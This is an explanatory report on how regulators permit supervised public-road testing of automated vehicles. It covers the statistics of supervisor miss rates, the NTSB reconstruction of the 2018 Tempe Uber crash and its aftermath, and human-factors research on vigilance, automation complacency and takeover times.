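# Regulatory conditions for testing automated systems that rely on human supervisors

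## Why do regulators let unfinished systems be tested under a human supervisor?

In supervised testing, an unfinished automated system runs in public or live conditions while a person, the supervisor, watches it and stands ready to step in when it fails. For example, a company sends a prototype self-driving car into ordinary traffic with an employee, called a "safety driver", in the driver's seat, and a regulator allows this because the employee can brake or steer. Developers also test other automated systems, including AI systems, under human oversight, but most of the law, accidents and data have come from cars and trucks.

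To get and keep permission to test, a developer must meet permit conditions. It must report crashes and other system failures to the regulator, and the supervisor must be fit, trained and attentive.

### Why anyone tests in public

Developers start with simulation and closed courses, where they can stage a child running out from behind a parked van a hundred times a day. But they can stage only situations somebody has thought of, and public roads produce others, such as mattresses on slip roads, police officers waving cars through a red light, and mixtures of weather and roadworks that nobody wrote into a test plan. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, a regulation adopted in April 2026, requires manufacturers to test under controlled conditions that simulate the intended roads "as closely as practicable" before testing on public roads.

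A regulator might instead demand proof of safety before allowing any driving on public roads, but that proof would have to come largely from driving on public roads. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, found that automated vehicles would have to drive millions of miles, if not billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths. Deaths are rare per mile even with human drivers. By RAND's figures, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one in about 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than this, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Developers also change the software during testing, so miles driven with an old version count only partly towards the new one.

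Everyone involved in testing these vehicles knows that they have defects. *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, a commentary on the 2018 crash in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian, argues that the purpose of running such vehicles is to find and fix defects, and that banning imperfect systems would in effect outlaw road testing.

A regulator that wants to allow testing needs a safeguard other than the quality of the system, and a person in the driver's seat is the obvious choice. The car usually still has a wheel and pedals, and the person already holds a licence. Traffic law also still applies to a person. California's rules, for example, require the test driver to obey the Vehicle Code whether the automation is on or off.

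The essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* acknowledges that such tests put the public at risk, since nobody expects either the car or its supervisor to be perfect. It treats the amount of risk as the real issue, and compares the test car to a teenage novice, who is allowed to drive with an adult in the car. The comparison is only partly apt, because a novice makes mistakes often enough to keep the adult alert, while a fairly good test system may give its supervisor nothing to do for hours.

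MITRE (2021), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, wrote that research has shown humans to be poor safety drivers, because they need time to regain awareness of the situation and lack formal training on their automated vehicles. If so, systems that rely on human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones, and a staged introduction with humans in the loop might not be feasible. The lack of training is a bigger problem for ordinary car owners than for test drivers, whom a regulator can require developers to train. The delay affects both, since even a professional who has looked away for two seconds has to work out what is happening before acting. Whether supervised testing is defensible therefore depends largely on how often supervisors fail to catch the problems they are there to catch.

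### The terms, and one short drive

An automated driving system is the hardware and software meant to perform the whole driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what is on it, but not choosing the destination. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines the usual scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems.

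| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises the system and intervenes whenever necessary |
| 3, conditional automation | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions | Need not supervise, but must respond when the system requests it or when the vehicle evidently breaks down |
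| 4, high automation | Performs the whole driving task under set conditions, and deals with its own failures, for instance by stopping safely | Nothing; anyone on board is a passenger |
| 5, full automation | Does the same on any road and in any conditions that a typical human driver could manage | Nothing; anyone on board is a passenger |

The "set conditions" are the roads, speeds, weather and times for which the developer designed the system, known as its operational design domain. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

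An automation level describes what the manufacturer intends the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively establish it. SAE International therefore holds that a Level 4 design stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Nobody needs to watch the road in a finished Level 4 car, but the supervisor in a test car has much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car. The Level 4 label is not evidence that the system can operate without a supervisor yet.

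Suppose a developer designs a Level 4 system to drive in one district of a city, by day, in dry weather, at up to 35 miles per hour, and sends out a test car for half an hour. Ten minutes in, the car begins to pull around a delivery van into the path of an oncoming bus, so the supervisor brakes and steers back. This is a takeover, because the supervisor assumes control from the automated system. It is also a disengagement, which is any switch from automated to manual control, regardless of who or what starts it or whether there was danger.

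Then it starts to rain. The system detects that it is about to leave its operational design domain and prompts the supervisor to drive. She takes over easily and switches the system back on when the road has dried. Near the end of the trip, while she is glancing at a screen, the car fails to slow for a man stepping off the kerb. He jumps back, and the car drives on without anybody touching the controls. At the depot she switches the system off to park.

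The log of this drive lists three disengagements, two of them harmless. It has no entry for the man at the kerb because the automated driving continued, so the developer will learn of him only if somebody reviews the recordings or the supervisor mentions him. Two failures needed intervention, one involving the bus and one involving the man, and the supervisor missed the second. The miss rate is the share of such failures that a supervisor does not catch in time. Here it is one in two, but one drive is far too little data to estimate it from.

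### From closed course to commercial service

Developers normally test first on closed courses, then on public roads with a supervisor, and then on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, before they open a commercial service. The supervisor therefore works when the developer knows least about how the system behaves in traffic.

According to The Robot Report's *California lawmakers open the gate for autonomous trucks in the state* (2026), California law requires a manufacturer to test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies for commercial deployment. It must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. Members of the public may ride along during the tests, but only free of charge.

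Fifty thousand miles of supervised driving is weak statistical evidence of safety. RAND's figures for 2013 include 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or one about every 1.3 million miles. A system that injured people ten times as often would still have roughly a two-in-three chance of covering 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. MITRE says more generally that miles driven are insufficient to prove safety. Supervised miles are more useful for finding defects and supplying evidence for the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the operation poses no unreasonable risk.

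Regulators control these steps through permits, which set conditions of entry, require reports during testing, and allow for sanctions. In California, for instance, a manufacturer submits a description of its safety case and trains its test drivers before testing starts. It then reports collisions and every takeover made in response to a system failure. The California DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit. A restriction may return a developer to an earlier step by requiring a test driver in a car that had been running without one.

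### The arithmetic of risk

A simple product expresses how much risk the supervisor leaves:

**harm per mile = failures needing intervention per mile × miss rate**

If a system needs a human to intervene once per 1,000 miles, and supervisors miss one in 1,000 of those failures, then one failure per million miles gets past the supervisor. These numbers are illustrative.

The product is the rate of uncaught failures, and not all of these cause harm. The man at the kerb jumped back, and in other cases another driver brakes or the road is empty. The injury rate is the product multiplied by the share of uncaught failures that hurt somebody. If that share were one in ten, the imaginary fleet would injure someone in this way once per 10 million miles.

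The formula condenses an argument from Koopman and Osyk (2019), who write in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a safety case for road tests must account for both the failures a developer expects and how effective supervisors are in practice, given failures of that type and frequency. Supervisors may become less effective as failures become rarer. Suppose the developer improves the system tenfold, to one failure per 10,000 miles, and the supervisors, with less to do, watch less closely and now miss one failure in 50. Uncaught failures then occur once per 500,000 miles, twice as often as before the improvement.

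When a developer reports that a supervisor took over, the regulator learns of a failure that the supervisor caught. With enough of these reports and the mileage, the regulator can roughly estimate the system's failure rate. The reports provide much less information about the miss rate, the share of failures that supervisors don't catch, because a missed failure tends to be recorded only when it ends in a crash. Measuring the miss rate requires examining the supervisors, for example with cameras that track their gaze or with probes, which are planned, safe test events that check whether a supervisor notices and responds.

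A regulator cannot judge the risk to the public from takeover reports alone, because the reports omit the failures that supervisors miss. If a fleet reports one necessary takeover per 1,000 miles, the public faces about one uncaught failure per million miles when supervisors miss one failure in 1,000, but about one per 9,000 miles when they miss one in ten. The risk differs more than a hundredfold, yet the reports are the same. Inattention also improves the record, because supervisors who miss half of all failures make half as many takeovers, so the system looks about twice as good as it is.

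Testing without a crash does not prove that the supervisors are reliable either. Over 50,000 miles, supervisors of the system in the first example would have to intervene about 50 times. Supervisors who miss one failure in 1,000 have a 95% chance of catching all 50, but those who miss one in 100 still have a chance of about 60%.

Lacking data on the system is just as serious as lacking data on its supervisors. If a regulator tested every supervisor rigorously and found that they missed one in 1,000 failures, but collected no reports on the system, it would not know whether the car needs intervention every 100 miles or every 100,000. Its estimate of uncaught failures could lie anywhere between one per 100,000 miles and one per 100 million.

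## What did the 2018 Tempe crash show about supervised testing?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and investigators concluded that its supervisor was looking down at her phone. It was the first fatal crash of a test vehicle under the control of a developmental automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Failures that supervisors miss usually leave little trace, but this car logged its decisions while a camera filmed the supervisor, so investigators could compare the two records.

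### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, traveling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone. The pedestrian was crossing from the median where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The automated driving system | The supervisor |
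|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes that she is stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicts that she will either stay put or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
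| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, again outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Ends the suppression, sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
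| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph |

The supervisor braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and on the usual goal of that type of object. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk.

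Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare supervisors for jaywalkers, and supervisors told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. The company was relying on its supervisors to cover a known gap in the software.

### Why the car left emergency braking to a person

Uber left emergencies to the human supervisor even though a computer can brake faster than a person. It was worried that the system would detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car manoeuvre violently.

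It therefore wrote a special rule for emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a build-up of braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The supervisor was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her that it had begun. If the danger remained and braking within the system's limits would prevent the collision, the system braked as hard as those limits allowed. If braking would not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

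Even without the one-second wait, the system could not have reached full permitted braking before impact. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and at the permitted rate of build-up, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the full 0.71 g. After the crash, Uber removed the wait, quadrupled the permitted rate of build-up and let the system brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

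The Volvo also had factory-installed emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, varying the pedestrian's speed and angle in 20 ways. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for the pedestrian to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

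Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians. However, independent evidence supports Volvo's assessment. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented or at least mitigated the crash. Uber also resolved the technical conflict by moving its radars to another frequency, and the two systems ran together when it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

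An attentive supervisor would probably also have prevented the crash. Nothing blocked the view, and the street lights were on. Four days later, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the same car along the road at 5 mph and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for, so the NTSB also made a more conservative estimate. It counted from when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane in a curve. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. An attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, depending on when she first noticed the pedestrian, while the actual supervisor had about one second.

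### A clean record and unwatched footage

Little in Uber's files suggested that this supervisor was a risk. She joined in June 2017 and completed three weeks of training in the classroom, on a closed track and on public roads with a mentor. She had since covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures how well a supervisor watches the road. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired or impaired on the night of the crash.

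But the video showed that, in the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads before the crash, the supervisor spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to cover a third of a mile. It came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for three seconds or more. The phone was out of the camera's view. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which supervisors logged unusual events, but its data showed no such activity. A streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

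Uber could have noticed this sort of behaviour earlier, because it already filmed its supervisors. Managers said they spot-checked the footage at random, but the company could not document how often, and acknowledged that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this supervisor's footage, so her clean record showed only that nobody had reported her.

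Between April 2017 and February 2018, even these sparse checks identified 18 supervisors who had broken Uber's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy prescribed dismissal for using a phone while operating a vehicle.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat beside them and logged events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made logging simpler, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The change removed a second observer, who might also have discouraged a colleague from watching television. The remaining supervisor sometimes had to look away from the road to do her job.

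The fleet's crash record gave no clear warning either. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The test car was the striking vehicle in only two. In one it clipped a bent bollard, and in the other the supervisor swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. A regulator who had asked only for crash reports would have seen mostly collisions in which other vehicles hit the test cars.

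Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a manager, who reviewed the video. Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four, with a compulsory break after two. The NTSB judged that having a second person and live monitoring only "begins to address" the deficiencies in oversight. Such monitoring may miss some inattention, because a camera can detect where people are looking more easily than what they notice.

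### Who or what caused the crash?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing supervisors ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, which is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it usually works. It attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. Uber's testing group had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. The other two contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by the Arizona Department of Transportation.

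The supervisor may not belong at the top of this list. The same report describes prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and finds that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A company that employs hundreds of people to do this can expect some of them to stop watching. On this view, the crash resulted from the nature of the job rather than from the particular supervisor on duty that night.

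The danger that human supervisors would stop paying attention was known before the crash. The NTSB asked six carmakers in 2017 to find better ways of detecting inattentive drivers, following a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in which a driver had relied too heavily on a Level 2 system. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the Tempe report that the Tempe crash was "predictable and avoidable". Jennifer Homendy, another board member, has said she does not use lane-centring in her own car because "I will get distracted".

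The NTSB reasoned that the supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. She was breaking a rule that Uber taught in the first week of training, and the NTSB considered her distraction deliberate. The timing supports that view. The show started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the tedium of that trip cannot have worn down her attention first. She may have concluded from 73 earlier runs that the car did not need her, but that differs from attention fading over an hour.

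When the NTSB determines a "probable cause", it does not assign fault or legal liability. It addressed all its recommendations from the Tempe investigation to organisations.

The supervisor's conduct can be both a cause of the crash and a predictable result of how Uber ran its tests. The second point matters more to a regulator, which has to write rules for future supervisors. If Uber had only replaced her, the new supervisor would still have worked alone, with footage that no one reviewed. It also matters little to the regulator whether supervisors look away deliberately or through inattention, since a developer that reviewed its footage would catch a long look at a phone either way.

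Only the supervisor was criminally charged. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the supervisor for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial jury weighed her conduct against her employer's.

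### Arizona's rules

Uber did not need a permit to test in Arizona. An executive order of August 2015 allowed companies to test automated vehicles as long as somebody, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, the governor signed a second order. It required companies testing with nobody in the vehicle to send the state a written statement that the vehicle met a few basic requirements, such as being able to reach a reasonably safe state after a failure. The transportation department had no process for verifying these statements.

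Arizona required companies that kept a person in the vehicle only to obey the laws that applied to ordinary vehicles, so Uber filed nothing with the state. Arizona in effect accepted the supervisor's presence as the safeguard, without asking how Uber trained her or checked that she was watching.

Eight days after the crash, the governor told the department to suspend Uber's testing, which Uber had already stopped in every city on 19 March. The suspension applied only to Uber, and when the NTSB published its report in late 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had. By then the state had created an institute to do research and recommend policy but had not introduced an application process.

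Arizona was not unusual in this. The NTSB counted 21 states with no rules on testing automated driving systems in June 2019. But members of Pennsylvania's task force told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the state's July 2018 testing guidance. At speeds above 25 mph, the guidance asks for either a second person in the car or enhanced training for a single supervisor.

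### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six nonbinding recommendations. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* gives the recommendations' status as of February 2021, and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, its web page on automation cases, adds later closing dates.

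| Number | Addressed to | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require anyone testing a developmental system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | NHTSA declined in 2020; still open in June 2026 |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate these assessments, including any plans for monitoring supervisors | NHTSA declined in 2020; still open in June 2026 |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive supervisors | No response by February 2021; no closing date listed since |
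| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | No response by February 2021; no closing date listed since |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the measures proposed for Arizona | Closed in December 2020 as "Acceptable Action" |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish introducing a safety management system, a formal company-wide method of controlling risk | Closed in April 2024 |

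The two closures are weaker evidence of progress than they may appear. The association only had to inform and encourage the states, so it could satisfy the NTSB even if no state changed its rules. Uber told investigators in 2019 that its safety management system would take four to five years to implement fully. Another developer later bought Uber's testing group, and the NTSB gives no reason on its web page for closing the recommendation to Uber.

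NHTSA (2020) explained its refusal in a letter to the NTSB. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information in self-assessments for safety, and it considered voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement.

The lack of consensus makes it hard to grade automated driving systems, and the NTSB itself acknowledged that a standard measure of how well they perceive the road would be hard to develop. But it is a weaker reason for refusing to require developers to submit the reports. A regulator does not need an agreed measure of driving skill to ask whether a company reviews its camera footage. The voluntary approach had also produced few reports. When the NTSB finished its investigation, 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing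 with a supervisor.

In its 2021 comments, the NTSB classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. It also called NHTSA's belief that companies carry out a rigorous safety analysis before testing on public roads "probably unrealistic". Besides Tempe, it cited a minor crash involving an automated shuttle in Las Vegas. The operating company had assured NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be able to take control. The attendant was paying attention when the crash happened, but he could not easily get to the manual controller.

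Federal policy has since remained largely voluntary on this point. In January 2025 NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a national framework for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles that companies could choose to join. The government announced a new framework in April 2025. Its aims include prioritising safety and removing regulatory barriers, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By March 2026 NHTSA had finalised one rule related to automated vehicle technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 NHTSA still listed both Tempe recommendations as open.

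## Why do supervisors miss failures, and how quickly can they take over?

The Tempe supervisor was looking at her phone, but people also miss failures while they are watching the road. Experiments point to four separate causes:

- People detect fewer rare signals the longer they have been on watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.
- They become complacent about automation that usually works.
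- They overlook things that seldom appear, even when they are fresh and have nothing else to do.
- They see the hazard but expect the system to deal with it.

A remedy for one cause of missed failures may do nothing for another. For example, a rest break can restore a tired supervisor's attention, but it won't correct her belief that the car will brake for an object in its lane.

### Time on watch

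In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study lapses of attention among radar operators. In his "clock test", published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about 10% within half an hour and then declined more gradually. A telephone call during the session raised it again, so the volunteers could still see the signal.

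*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites Mackworth's research for a much stronger claim, that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The clock test showed only a moderate decline. But a moderate decline matters a great deal if a developer is counting on very few misses. If supervisors catch 99.9% of failures when fresh and 98.9% an hour later, they are missing eleven times as many.

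Driving is less monotonous than watching a dial, so it may hold attention better. But Mackworth's volunteers had about a dozen double steps to find in each half hour, while a supervisor may wait days for the car to make a serious mistake. After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced a compulsory break after two hours in the driver's seat, the length of Mackworth's whole session.

### Attention that goes elsewhere

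*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People attend to the work that seems to need it, so their complacency need not come from tiredness or laziness.

Parasuraman and two colleagues had demonstrated the effect in 1993. Their volunteers did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its misses when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the misses.

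Uber's logging tablet created this kind of competition for attention. The 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it, so hiring experienced people would not have solved the problem.

### Rare targets

Even people with only one task miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%. They also decided more quickly that an image had no tool when tools were rare, which suggests they gave up searching sooner.

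In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people who looked for two kinds of target at the same time missed the rarer kind more often and found it more slowly. A general loss of alertness does not explain this difference, because it should have affected both kinds.

It is less clear how many of these misses are failures to see. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), by Fleck and Mitroff, attributes many of them to hasty responses, which people correct if the experiment lets them. That would be fairly encouraging for road testing, because a supervisor who wrongly dismisses a pedestrian can look again if the car has not yet reached the pedestrian. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that researchers tried. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve detection, which suggests that haste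 is not the whole problem. The only one that improved detection was interrupting the long runs of mostly empty images with bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. Those people also reported more targets that were not there.

### Watching the hazard and waiting for the car

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed in test-track experiments that a driver can look straight at a hazard and still hit it. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the drivers' movements in detail.

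Seventy-six people each supervised a Volvo for half an hour as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The researchers had told them that they must supervise at all times and that the automation would not handle certain things, such as objects in the lane. The car in front then swerved away to reveal a stationary balloon car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The drivers had already glimpsed the object from the top of a crest. The Volvo did not brake or warn them, and 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object.

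All but one of the 76 drivers were looking at the road in the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel and about half never steered. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference, since 9 of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go. Nearly all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act.

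Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who trust the automation expect it to brake, so they let an object grow larger in their view before they react. Drivers who reported high trust typically began steering 1.1 seconds before they reached the object, and those who reported low trust 1.9 seconds before. All 21 who crashed were in the high-trust group. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced the answers. About 70% of those who crashed had also paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so a mistaken expectation was probably not their only problem. Still, a camera tracking their gaze in the final seconds would have recorded nearly all of them as attentive.

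According to *Vehicle automation can leave drivers “out of the loop” and at risk*, a Scimex press release on Macquarie University research, drivers' ability to take control depends on how fully and accurately they understand the automation. The test-track results suggest that explaining the system to drivers is not enough to give them that understanding. Sixty of the 76 drivers had detailed classroom training on the system's limits, and the other 16 had read written instructions. Some drivers could presumably have listed those limits and still expected the car to stop.

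### Bainbridge's argument

All four problems tend to get worse as automation improves, because failures become rarer and people have more reason to trust the system. Bainbridge made the general argument in 1983, drawing on industrial process plants and aircraft flight decks.

Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something abnormal happens. The operator's manual skills and detailed knowledge of the process then decay, because the machine now does the work that maintained them. An operator who has only been watching also needs time to work out what is going on, which an operator already in control would know. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A takeover from automation also demands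 more skill than routine control did, because it usually comes when something has gone wrong.

The usual ways of keeping operators alert have weaknesses. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can summon the operator, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. "Ironies of Automation" concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, since their operators so rarely intervene.

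Some parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to test driving better than others. Supervisors who drive in daily life practise steering and braking, so those skills are less likely to fade. Keeping track of the situation matters more on the road than in a plant, because a supervisor who has lost track may have only three seconds to catch up. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Taken literally, that rule would prohibit much supervised road testing. It is probably too strict for cars, since ordinary drivers regularly deal with hazards at a few seconds' notice, although they are already steering and watching the road for themselves when they do.

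*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to her paper, objects to treating human variability mainly as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that variability is an indispensable asset and that few of the usual human-factors remedies would work without it. Developers put a person in a test car for much the same reason, because a person can respond to situations that nobody programmed the car to handle. This supports having a supervisor, but it doesn't show how often the supervisor will catch a failure.

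Bainbridge also considered making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, but advised against it because they would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators went on making the decisions themselves and checking the computer only added to their work. Such distrust is harmful in a finished plant, but a supervisor of an unfinished car ought to distrust it to some extent. On the test track, none of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed. However, distrustful supervisors will also take over unnecessarily more often, and some of these takeovers will involve sharp braking in front of other traffic.

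People may not learn how much to trust a system on their own. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), a driving-simulator study, cites earlier findings that users are insensitive to a system's reliability unless they get feedback or an accurate description of it. It also cites evidence that false alarms may damage trust more than misses do. A test car that brakes for shadows might therefore keep its supervisors warier than one that sometimes fails to detect pedestrians, although missing a pedestrian is far more dangerous.

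### From noticing to braking

To take over, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, realise that the system will not deal with it, decide whether to brake or steer, and then move her hands and feet. At 45 mph, the car travels about 20 metres for every second this takes.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to almost 20 seconds.

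| Situation | Average takeover time | Distance travelled at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a prominent red stop sign, in one experiment | 0.87 s | 17 m |
| Urgent situations | 2.25 s | 45 m |
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 54 m |
| Driver holding a device | 3.61 s | 72 m |

The car covers these distances before it begins to slow. It then needs another 29 metres to stop under hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, so the total with an average takeover is about 83 metres.

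Experiments that change one condition at a time give a better idea of what causes delay. Holding a device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, or 27 metres of travel. Much of that delay may be physical, because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and processing the warning. Drivers doing a visual task with their hands free took only 0.29 seconds longer than drivers with no other task. Surrounding traffic added about half a second, probably because drivers checked around them before acting. Drivers who had already made one takeover in the experiment were a second faster the next time.

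Takeover time depends partly on how much time drivers have. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average. People with time to spare use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position, so the overall average overstates how long they need in an emergency. However, several studies found that drivers who were short of time or mentally busy responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

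### Failures that give no warning

In 486 of the 520 conditions, a sound, message or vibration told the driver to take over. Such a request largely removes the need for the driver to notice a problem, and it helps the driver understand the situation by indicating that the system cannot handle it. But a system can request help only with problems that it detects. In Tempe, Uber's software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about four metres from the pedestrian.

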